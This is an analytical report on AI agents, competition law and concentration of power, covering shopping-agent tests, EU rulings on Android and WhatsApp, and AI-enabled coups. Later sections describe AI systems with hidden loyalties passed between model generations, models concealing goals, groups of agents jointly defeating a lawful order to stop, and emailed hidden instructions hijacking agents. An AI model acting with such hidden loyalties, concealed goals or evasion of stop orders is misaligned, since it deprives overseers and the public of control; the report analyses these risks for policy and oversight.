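Between May 20 and 30, 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence ran its own test of how agents find products. It used an AI model to write 350 questions a buyer might ask, with 100 each on electronics, household appliances and transport and 50 on hotels, and staff checked them. It added 200 follow-up questions on electronics and appliances to request specific offers with prices from French shops. The authority put all 550 to ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer interfaces (APIs), with web search switched on. It recorded which sites each one consulted and which ones ChatGPT cited in its answers. Gemini's answers had no citations in the text, so the authority could measure the gap between sites consulted and sites cited only for ChatGPT.

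| Site | Questions | ChatGPT consulted it | ChatGPT cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (discussion forum) | 350 first questions | 306 | 2 |
| Wikipedia | 350 first questions | 112 | 7 |
| TechRadar (product reviews) | 350 first questions | 80 | 27 |
| Reddit | 200 follow-ups | 171 | 0 |
| Darty (shop) | 200 follow-ups | 68 | 52 |
| Boulanger (shop) | 200 follow-ups | 47 | 42 |

ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87% of the first questions but almost never cited it. The opinion gives 49% for the follow-ups, but that figure seems to come from dividing by 350 instead of 200, and the counts imply about 86%. In contrast, ChatGPT cited the shops Darty and Boulanger most of the times it consulted them. A shopper who checks the links would see where to buy the television but not the forum posts that may have helped to select it. However, ChatGPT may have found nothing useful in those posts and ignored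 them, and the test can't show whether they changed the recommendation.

If the forum posts do matter, whoever writes them has some of the power over the recommendation. The opinion describes a growing practice among sellers of adapting websites, customer reviews and social media posts so that agents will pick up a product.

The sources varied greatly by agent. Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo for 174 of the 200 follow-ups, while ChatGPT did so for 32. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which gave English-language sites more weight. A French shop could therefore appear often in one agent's answers and hardly at all in the other's.

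The results are only weak evidence of self-preference. Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, more than any other site for the first questions, at 68 out of 350, compared with 30 for ChatGPT. But YouTube has many product reviews, and the travel sites Kayak and Skyscanner, which compete with Google's flight search, were also among the ten sites Gemini consulted most. The consumer version of Gemini may behave differently, because it seems to be connected to more of Google's services than the version the authority tested.

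The authority warns that the test has no statistical significance and that nobody should treat the results as established findings. The test also didn't vary anything, such as the order of the offers or whether a seller had paid, so it can show where an agent looked but not why the agent preferred one seller.

### Which sellers agents choose

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research and elsewhere, simulated a market with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search tool presented them with the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage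 over a good one.

In such a market, a gatekeeper could favour a partner without altering the ranking. It could give the partner a faster connection, which would lead agents to choose it more often. An outside inspector who examined only the ranking rules would miss this.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied position more directly in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They had agents based on several leading models buy from a mock shopping site, and randomly varied each product's place on the page, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure how these affected what the agents bought. All the models favoured the top row, but the favoured column varied by model. They were less likely to buy a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to buy one that the site endorsed. Small changes to a product's description, tailored to the model, could also increase a seller's sales substantially.

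These results are mixed for a company hoping to become a gatekeeper. Openly labelling a product as an advert seems to make agents less likely to choose it, which makes such adverts a poor product to sell. An endorsement makes agents more likely to choose a product, but in this experiment the shopping site awarded it, so the site gained influence over the agent. The agent's supplier could presumably overcome both effects through training or instructions, but neither experiment tested this. Both experiments used 2025 models that have since been replaced, so the effects may now be larger or smaller.

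### How well the case holds up

Cheap entry is a good reply to the claim that nobody will be able to challenge the leading firms. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves became leaders without owning a phone system or an office suite. Anthropic did it partly by selling through companies that already had business customers, at a time when Microsoft was building Copilot into its own software. Open-weight models make a challenge cheaper still. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the best of them are approaching the leading closed models and often beat older ones. But a downloaded model comes without users, access to their email or a place on their phones. It weakens the hold of the firms that supply models much more than the hold of those that own WhatsApp or Android. (The European Commission has for now ordered Meta to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp.)

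The leading firms also compete hard with one another. The news article behind the 84% figure reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time, which would be unlikely if users were locked in. Many people and companies use several agents, partly because the basic versions are free. This protects sellers as well as users. If a traveller asks two agents, a hotel left out by one can still appear in the other's results, so it loses fewer bookings if it refuses to pay a commission.

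That protection may weaken as agents do more. People can easily ask two chatbots the same question, but few would want two agents managing the same calendar and bank account. If people each settle on one agent, three strong firms could compete fiercely for users while each still charges sellers for access to its own users. This makes the bottleneck argument more convincing than the prediction of a single monopoly.

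The best reason to doubt that agents have become gatekeepers yet is that they place well under 1% of online orders. PPC Land also relays a report that Walmart's early checkout inside ChatGPT turned shoppers into buyers at about a third of the rate of links to its site. But a firm can divert customers without handling their payments. The same outlet describes an experiment that randomly varied whether more than a thousand desktop Chrome users saw Google's AI summaries above their search results. When a summary appeared, clicks from the unpaid results to other websites fell by 39.8%. This is strong evidence that an AI answer in a default position can redirect people, although Google already had that position through its search engine.

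Shops have also long dealt with intermediaries. After more than two decades of search engines and price-comparison sites, about 48% of traffic to French online shops still came directly in the first half of 2024, according to figures in the Autorité de la concurrence's opinion. But search had come to control access to a large share of the rest, with 39% of all traffic coming from unpaid search results.

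The largest shops can also block agents. Amazon has blocked those from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity, and in March 2026 it won an American court order against Perplexity making purchases on behalf of users. That order was suspended pending appeal when the French opinion appeared. Amazon has its own shopping agent, so its customers may end up with Amazon as their gatekeeper. A small hotel or shop that blocked agents would mostly make itself harder for its own customers to find.

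## Competition and access rules for AI agents

A hotel can more easily refuse to pay an agent's commission if its guests also use other agents. Some rules that regulators and researchers propose would therefore make it easier for people to use a rival agent. Others would limit what an agent's supplier can do once people rely on the agent.

Interoperability, the ability of rival agents and services to work together on practical terms, has advanced furthest because EU law already requires some of it. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets duties for gatekeepers, which are very large platforms that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has named in advance. The Commission does not have to prove each time that a gatekeeper has harmed competition.

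### Opening Android

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper that owns an operating system to give outside services the same access to its features as its own services get, free of charge. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified what this means for AI services on Google's Android, which about 60% of mobile users in the EU have. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features. Google must let an outside agent start when the user says its wake word or holds down the home button. With the user's consent, the agent must be able to read the screen, use the microphone and camera, and search data that apps keep on the phone. It must also be able to run in the background and use the AI models already on the phone or install its own.

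The most important features for buying things are those that let an agent operate other apps. An app's developer can publish a list of tasks, such as "send a message", that agents may carry out in the app. If the developer hasn't, the agent can open the app in a separate window and tap through it as a person would, but Android currently allows only Google's services to do this. A traveller's agent could book a room this way in a hotel's own app, though the hotel might try to block it, as Amazon has blocked agents from its shop.

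Scott Morton (2026) explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that, until now, only a phone's default assistant could search the data that apps store there, and a phone can have only one default. The decision removes the requirement to be the default, so someone could keep Gemini and try a rival alongside it.

Google has until August 1, 2027 to make most of these changes, and another year to let several agents listen for their wake words at once. Many of the deadlines in the Commission's April draft were seven months earlier. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court intervenes.

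Google is appealing a second decision, which requires it to share anonymised search data with other search engines from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that AI chatbots with search functions qualify for this data, which agents could use to get better at finding things.

### Reopening WhatsApp

The WhatsApp case is based on ordinary competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival messaging services, but that rule covers only services that people use to message each other.

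Until January 2026, people could message assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants, and the ban left only Meta's own. Poke's developer and two European start-ups complained. In March Meta offered to readmit rivals for a fee, and in May it offered one free month.

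On June 9 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the old free terms within five working days. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. The Commission can impose interim measures like this one before it finishes an investigation if there seems to be an infringement and waiting could do irreparable harm. The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

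Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The Commission has since published its full reasoning, rejecting Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The Commission has rarely issued interim orders. Its only other one under the current rules was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The General Court suspended an earlier order, from 2001 (Houthoff's *A rare show of force*, 2026).

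Meta complains that OpenAI and other very large companies now get for free a product that European businesses pay for. That is reasonable if the fee was modest. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said without giving details that competitors could not have sustained the fee (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

The order lets assistants reach users, but gives them much less access than the Android decision would. Users can chat with an assistant on WhatsApp, but it can't operate the phone's other apps. Even with this emergency procedure, rivals went without their old access for about five months. Italy and Brazil had acted sooner and secured exemptions for their own users, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*.

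### Where the Digital Markets Act stops

The Act covers companies only for certain listed types of service, such as operating systems, search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. Google must open Android because the Commission has designated Android. A company whose only large product is an AI agent has no such duties unless the agent fits one of the listed types. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that this is true no matter how important the agent becomes. Legal scholars disagree about whether the Commission could interpret the existing types to include agents or lawmakers would have to amend the Act.

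Suppose Google's search engine uses AI to recommend hotels and puts Google's own booking service first. The Act forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies, so the Commission can intervene. If ChatGPT favours a hotel that pays OpenAI for each booking, the Act does not apply unless the Commission designates ChatGPT. The Android decision could strengthen OpenAI, because it would give ChatGPT the same access to Android phones as Gemini without restricting what OpenAI charges hotels.

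ICLE objects more broadly that lawmakers wrote the Act for older platforms. Nearly every duty in it responds to something a particular technology company had already done, and AI markets may develop differently. But although lawmakers adopted the Act before ChatGPT came out, the Commission has been able to apply it to agents on Android because Article 6(7) requires equal access to whatever features the platform's owner uses. The objection is much stronger when applied to the Act's list of service types. In its first review of the Act, the Commission has asked whether to change that list, and it accepts that competition law will have to deal with some problems in AI.

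Britain has no such list, but under a 2024 law its Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity after an investigation, and then write requirements for that company. In October 2025 it gave this status to Google in search and to both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covered Google's AI summaries and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant, which the authority said it would keep under review. This approach can adapt to agents more easily, but each designation requires an investigation.

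According to Scott Morton, the United States has no comparable instrument and relies on lawsuits. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. A year later the court barred exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine and the Gemini app. The ruling helps rivals get onto phones, but doesn't entitle them to the features that Gemini uses there.

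### The French recommendations

The Autorité de la concurrence made six recommendations in its July opinion, none of them binding:

1. Apply existing law fully, try non-binding guidance before new rules, and make any new rules at EU level.
2. Watch large companies' investments in rival agent developers, whether users can really choose an agent other than the built-in one, and what determines how agents rank services.
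3. Keep the channels through which agents are sold open, and consider bringing cloud marketplaces for AI models under the Digital Markets Act.
4. Help people compare offers, through public education, enforcement of consumer law and technical study of agents.
5. Make large companies' services work with outside agents, and let users change agents without losing significant information or functions.
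6. Develop standards for shopping by agent openly, so that no dominant company controls them.

The last two depend on the companies. For the sixth, an open body with seats for small shops would publish each proposed change to a standard, take objections from shops and agent developers, and reject changes that work only with one company's payment service.

### What a user has to carry over

Suppose a traveller in the EU has used Gemini on an Android phone for two years and wants to switch to a rival. Different rules cover the different things they would need to take with them.

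| What the traveller needs | Which rule helps | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| History | EU data-protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of data they provided. The fifth French recommendation would go further but is voluntary. | Correct the new agent where it lacks the old one's conclusions, such as "prefers quiet rooms". |
| Permissions | The Android decision forbids Google to make consent more cumbersome for rivals than for its own services. | Grant each permission again. |
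| Payment authority | EU payment law requires the payer's consent, but neither it nor the Android decision transfers a spending limit. | Set a new limit and cancel the old one. |
| Connected accounts | The Android decision covers Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other Google apps. Other developers choose which tasks to offer. | Log in again to shops, hotels and airlines, some of which may refuse agents. |

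Letting users transfer their history more easily would make the biggest difference. In the earlier example, if a complete transfer cut the work of switching from five hours to one, leaving would make sense once the old agent's worse deals cost the user more than 20 euros, instead of 100.

A spending permission that one agent could copy to another would also be valuable to a thief. A better rule would let users who switch agents grant a new permission quickly and be certain that the old one has ended. Otherwise, both agents may order the same product, such as detergent.

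### Fair ranking and loyalty

Rules on ranking and loyalty are meant to protect people who don't know that their agent serves them badly, since switching can't help them. A fair-ranking rule would forbid the supplier to favour its own products or secret partners, and require it to explain the main reasons for its rankings. However, the supplier may be unable to give a useful explanation.

A regulator could instead test what the agent does. It could send the same request 1,000 times and, in a randomly chosen half, tell the agent that a certain hotel pays a commission. If the agent picked that hotel 200 times out of 500 without the commission and 300 times out of 500 with it, the commission would have raised the hotel's chances from 40% to 60%. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. The regulator would need the supplier's cooperation, though, because the influence might come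 from training or hidden instructions.

A duty of loyalty goes further than fair ranking. Trustees and lawyers already owe one to the people they act for. For an agent, the duty would fall on the company that supplies it, and would require the agent to put its user's interests ahead of the supplier's. (It would not excuse breaking the law on the user's behalf.)

Suppose two hotels suit a traveller equally well. One costs 140 euros, and the other costs 148 euros and pays the agent's supplier a 15-euro commission. With no rule, the agent may book the more expensive hotel. A duty to disclose would still allow this if the traveller were told about the commission. A duty of loyalty would require the agent to book the 140-euro hotel, unless the supplier passed on more than 8 euros of the commission to the traveller, which would make the other hotel cheaper.

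Disclosure is much easier to enforce, but it does little for someone who has told the agent to book without asking. A loyalty rule would protect that person, but suppliers that can't keep commissions would have to earn money in some other way, probably from subscriptions. The French authority estimates that a complex task costs 1.20 dollars, so someone who gave an agent 100 such tasks a month would cost the supplier 120 dollars. Krier's proposal that governments or charities pay for basic agents would matter more under a loyalty rule.

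### Agents on the user's own hardware

Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argued in 2025 for "agent advocates", which users control and which serve users' interests, as opposed to agents that platforms control. They called for public access to computing power, shared protocols, safety standards and market rules to make such advocates possible.

Users can gain control by running the agent on their own phone or computer with an open-weight model. They then hold their own history and can keep it when they replace the model. The Android decision would help by giving outside models the same access to the phone's hardware as Google's models have. But a phone can run only fairly small models, and Scott Morton notes that cheap phones handle less than expensive ones.

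An encrypted private cloud could run larger models. Before sending a request, the user's device gets a signed record from the server's chip showing what software the server is running. The device continues only if that software is on a published list. It then encrypts the request so only that server can read it, and the server deletes the data when it has finished. The company that owns the server can't read the request, but the user still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever inspected the software.

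Neither arrangement ensures that an agent acts in the user's interest. A model that favours certain sellers because of its training will still favour them when it runs on the user's own phone, and the agent still depends on outside booking services for its list of hotels.

### Security and timing

Google argues that the Android decision gives outside apps deep permissions that bypass the phone's safety guardrails (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). This is a real danger because someone could email hidden instructions, and a badly built agent that read them might forward the user's bank statements. Gemini is vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but Google's restrictions limit how many agents have this much access.

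The Commission's answer is to let Google restrict sensitive features, such as operating other apps, to agents certified as meeting privacy and security standards. Google and independent bodies will assess agents and must decide within four weeks, and Google may not add commercial conditions. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves gaps. The list of features that may need certification omits continuous access to the microphone and camera, for which the Commission relies on the user's consent. An agent may also become less safe after certification if its developer replaces the model.

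Scott Morton gives privacy objections less weight. Apple has held back its new AI version of Siri in the EU and blames the Digital Markets Act. She replies that users are asking for an assistant that reads their email, and that Apple can set standards for outside developers. Her argument holds for the user's own data, but an inbox also contains messages from friends and colleagues who haven't agreed to this. The delay is still a drawback of the rule for people in the EU, even if Apple eventually gives in, as Scott Morton expects.

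ICLE also warns that early rules could discourage innovation before anyone knows what the market will look like. Its best evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic grew large even though Google had far more data. Scott Morton favors early rules because of what happened in search, where American and European authorities pursued Google for more than a decade with little success. She also expects open access to draw AI companies to Europe, but that seems less likely, since a company in California can use the same access to reach European customers.

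The Commission can open Android without predicting which agents will succeed. If Google would not have dominated the market even without the rule, the rule will have created some engineering work and some security risk. Requiring shops by law to adopt a particular standard for agents would be riskier while buying through agents is still rare.

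## The case that automation frees leaders from needing other people's cooperation

Competition rules limit what a firm can do to its customers and rivals. They do little about what a president, a general or a chief executive can do with AI agents inside their own organisation, which is the subject of the critics' second claim. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders can do little alone. A ruler needs soldiers, police and clerks, and a chief executive needs staff.
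2. These people can refuse an order, stall, resign, or report it to a court or a newspaper.
3. AI systems could come to do most of this work, and whoever trains and instructs them could make them obey one person.
4. A leader with such systems could therefore do things that subordinates would now prevent.

History supports the argument's assumption that even dictators depend on other people. Established democracies rarely suffer coups, largely because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI will be able to do these people's work, and whom it will obey.

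A leader would not have to replace everyone. Suppose an illegal plan requires 1,000 people to know about it, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI cuts the number to 100 people, that chance rises to 37%, and with 10 people it is 90%. People don't actually decide independently, since fear and loyalty both spread, so large groups keep secrets more often than this calculation suggests. Block's removal of its middle managers is a mild case, because thousands of employees who could object remain.

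### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and identify three things that would make this more likely.

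One way a leader could stop needing other people's cooperation is to have an AI workforce that is openly loyal to that leader alone. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey the commander. The developer might then train the system to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling which should prevail when they conflict. A company could make a similar mistake if its managers decided that ethical limits slowed the engineers down and had its agents follow any legal instruction. A war or a pandemic would leave less time to argue about such choices.

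It is hard to say what the system should do instead. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. To prevent a coup, a fully autonomous system would have to judge for itself whether orders were legal, and sometimes refuse a commander who insisted they were. Many officers would be reluctant, with good reason, to use a weapon like that.

AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to be responsible, because companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI. If one generation were secretly loyal to the chief executive, it could pass that loyalty on to its successors, some of which might end up in government. An army that inspected a system thoroughly before buying it might still miss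 the loyalty, because the tampering could have happened several generations earlier.

The evidence for this is thin. Researchers have trained models to conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it, but in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover. Building it into a leading product would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve too, but worries that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model and its training data.

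The last danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have AI capabilities that everyone else lacks. This wouldn't require anyone to put AI in charge of soldiers or ministries. Rising training costs leave fewer companies able to compete, and those companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI progress speeds up, a few months could become a very large lead. Access could also narrow inside a company. Ordinary researchers need the best models to do their jobs, but if AI takes over those jobs, perhaps only senior executives will still have access.

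These dangers reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access could add a hidden loyalty that nobody else had the means to find. A president with exclusive access could get better advice than the legislature on getting loyal systems adopted.

The report also covers selective enforcement, which is less dramatic than a coup. Governments don't fully use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. If clerical work became almost free, a leader could have all of their opponents' tax returns and building permits examined while leaving supporters alone. The officials who might have objected to singling out opponents would no longer be involved. This seems a more pressing danger than a coup because it needs only competent office work and a leader willing to misuse it.

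### What AI can do in late 2026

Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and hacking. It also assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, it described these capabilities as far beyond the AI of the time.

Automation has advanced fastest in computer security. In April, Anthropic introduced the model Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and judged that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its successors are better. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, compared with 78.3% for the previous version (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

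Office work and robotics are further behind but improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, up from its predecessor's 17.9%. On a simulated robotics test, it scores 64.9%, and its predecessor scored 27.6%. But a simulation is much easier than patrolling a city, and a ministry that got only 41% of its work right would soon stop functioning. Planning and administration are harder to measure, because no computer can check whether a political strategy is good.

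A leader therefore could not replace an army or a civil service with AI today, but could replace part of an office, and the example of the 1,000 people shows that this already makes a difference.

### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of society without anyone seizing it. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. Wages make up about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses mostly have to hire people and sell to people.

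States depend on people in the same way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and over time this has pushed many governments to educate their citizens and extend the vote. States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on their citizens and tend to answer less to them.

A government that relies on taxes from ordinary people has a reason to look after them that doesn't depend on elections, and it would lose that reason if most of its revenue came from companies that run on AI. Suppose it collects 80 billion euros a year from people and 20 billion from these companies. A policy that cuts people's incomes by 10% and raises the companies' profits by 5% would lose it 8 billion and bring in 1 billion. If the companies paid the 80 billion and the people paid the 20 billion, the same policy would lose it 2 billion and bring in 4 billion. A government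 that cared only about revenue would reject the policy in the first case and adopt it in the second. Voters could still throw that government out, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always spread through people, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, harmful ideas could last longer.

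Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. A company replaces workers with AI because its competitors do. Money that used to go to wages goes to the owners of AI, who spend some of it on lobbying and on persuading the public that automation is good. Laws and attitudes then favour more automation, which brings the owners more money. Meanwhile, people have less to spend, so their boycotts do less damage, and fewer have jobs where they could strike.

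The state could remedy this by taxing the owners and sharing out the money, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes. This would move the problem from the economy to politics, where people would be in a weaker position. Giving the state power over culture, to protect people from manipulative AI, carries the same risk.

The result might look like success for a long time, because people could be richer than ever even as a shrinking share of the economy responded to what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think that, at the extreme, people could struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

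Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone seeking power, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. It requires only that companies and governments fear falling behind. This makes it harder to prevent than a coup, where a society can watch for people who want power. The claim is also harder to test, because the early stages would look much like ordinary economic growth.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the kind of feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to their society, and they organise, strike and change governments. They also react to what they expect. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before AI was capable of taking control.

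The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that those who resist will lose out to competitors who don't. But a law that binds every company removes that disadvantage, at least within one country. Neither paper estimates how strong resistance would be compared with the pressure to automate, so Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but no reason to think it unlikely.

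### Officials who only sign

A society could also keep all its offices and elections while its officials decide less and less. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is, and who then leave AI to carry out the new laws. These politicians can reject any draft, but they choose only from what the AI offers.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, extend this to a case in which the official gives a clear order and it has no effect. They ask whether a civilian authority could still stop a particular job at a large computing centre that agents help to run. They use "capture" to mean that the authority can't stop the job and has no independent way to regain control, even though it keeps its legal powers and may own the machines.

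This could happen without any agent exceeding its permissions. One office clerk might be allowed to mark invoices as urgent, and another to pay urgent invoices without a second signature. Each permission is sensible, but together they allow a payment that no manager approved. Sahoo and Shenk worked through an imaginary system of five agents, which can form 31 groups, counting single agents. Starting from normal conditions, no single agent could defeat a lawful order to stop, but 10 of the 31 groups could. Similarly, no emergency power was dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations were.

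The two researchers did this by hand, with no code and no experiment, and their agents follow fixed rules and don't learn or plan. The result therefore shows that an inspector who approves agents one at a time can miss a dangerous combination, but not that any real system has this fault or that anyone would gain politically if one did. Still, the analysis fills a gap in the argument about coups. A company or faction could keep full control of the agents while the lawful government lost it, and the government might find out only when it gave an important order.

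### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Selected organisations have already had exclusive access to an advanced AI model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anyone with the model could have used such flaws to break into other people's computers, so the company withheld it from the public. It gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

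Defenders gained a great deal. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious in open-source software. They confirmed 90.6% as genuine but only 62.4% as serious.

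But a private company had chosen whom to protect. In May, Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) reported that the European Commission had tried for weeks without success to get access to the model. Large American banks had it, while European banks, many of them running old software, did not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access. Some of those that already had it, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so the choice also affected who would win customers.

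Anthropic later explained how it chose its partners. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that an attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it tends to leave out small countries, whose tax offices and hospitals matter just as much to those who depend on them.

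The company was not choosing freely, however. According to Schaefer, the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. An order on June 12 then barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no details of the security concern, and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

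The restrictions ended on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Within three months, first a company and then a government decided who could use some of the world's most powerful AI, and neither had to follow a procedure that outsiders could inspect or appeal.

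This episode was nowhere near a coup, since the partners received a tool for repairing software and nobody tried to gain political power with it. But it shows that exclusive access can arise quickly and for good reasons. A general release would have given the model to attackers, and withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place. Giving it to selected defenders was probably the best option, but that doesn't mean the developer should be the one to select them. Anthropic suggested at the outset that an independent body might eventually take over such work. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's dealings with governments, agreed in May that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

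Access has since widened. In August, Anthropic made the model available through its security product and announced a $35 million fund for freely shared software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with safeguards that block or limit its use in dangerous areas. Anthropic still decides who may use the model without those safeguards.

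### Rivals, refusals and the need for people

Competition did some good in the Mythos case. About a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI was sharing its own security model with the European Commission, governments and businesses. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because others could stop it. But Forethought fears that one developer will pull far ahead.

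Even close rivals may be a poor check on a government, though. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies, and in the same few weeks the US government shut off one company's models and asked the other to restrict its own. Competition between them limits what either chief executive could do alone, but it would be much less of an obstacle to a president who could give orders to both.

AI models might refuse orders that would help someone seize power. Companies already train them to turn down harmful requests, and could train them to turn down these orders too. This could work better than relying on officials, most of whom may go along with a bad order. If a model reliably refuses such an order, every copy of it will refuse. The same uniformity is a risk if the model is trained to obey, so the protection depends on the few people who decide how to train it. Current safeguards mainly restrain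 customers, and Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make them impossible to bypass. They would restrain a company's chief executive even less, since the executive could demand a version without them.

A company can refuse to allow some uses of its models. Anthropic resisted letting the American military use its models for certain kinds of warfare, and Schaefer reports that it was then left out of a deal to supply AI for classified networks. But the government could still get AI from other suppliers. A general's refusal likewise achieves little if the next person in line agrees.

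Leaders also have reason to be wary of relying on AI. If auditors can't find a hidden loyalty in an AI system, a president can't either, and the systems that replaced the president's guards might secretly serve the company that made them or pursue goals that nobody chose. This risk should deter a cautious leader, but people who attempt coups are seldom cautious, and they have always had to trust accomplices whose loyalty they couldn't check. If the AI did act against the leader, the public would hardly be better off.

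The strongest objection for now is that institutions still need people. Anthropic's Mythos found software flaws much faster than people could fix them. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. A leader who automated half of a ministry would probably run into similar delays in the half that still relied on people.

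That protection is weaker than it looks, partly because a leader doesn't need every institution to work. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. AI is also taking over the repairs. Companies used another Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than repairs to open-source software largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteer maintainers. Those fixes were delayed less by the limits of AI than by the need for maintainers' approval. Rules that require a person's approval can keep people necessary even after their skills are no longer needed, as long as leaders can't abolish the rules by themselves.

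## Proposals to divide control over powerful AI

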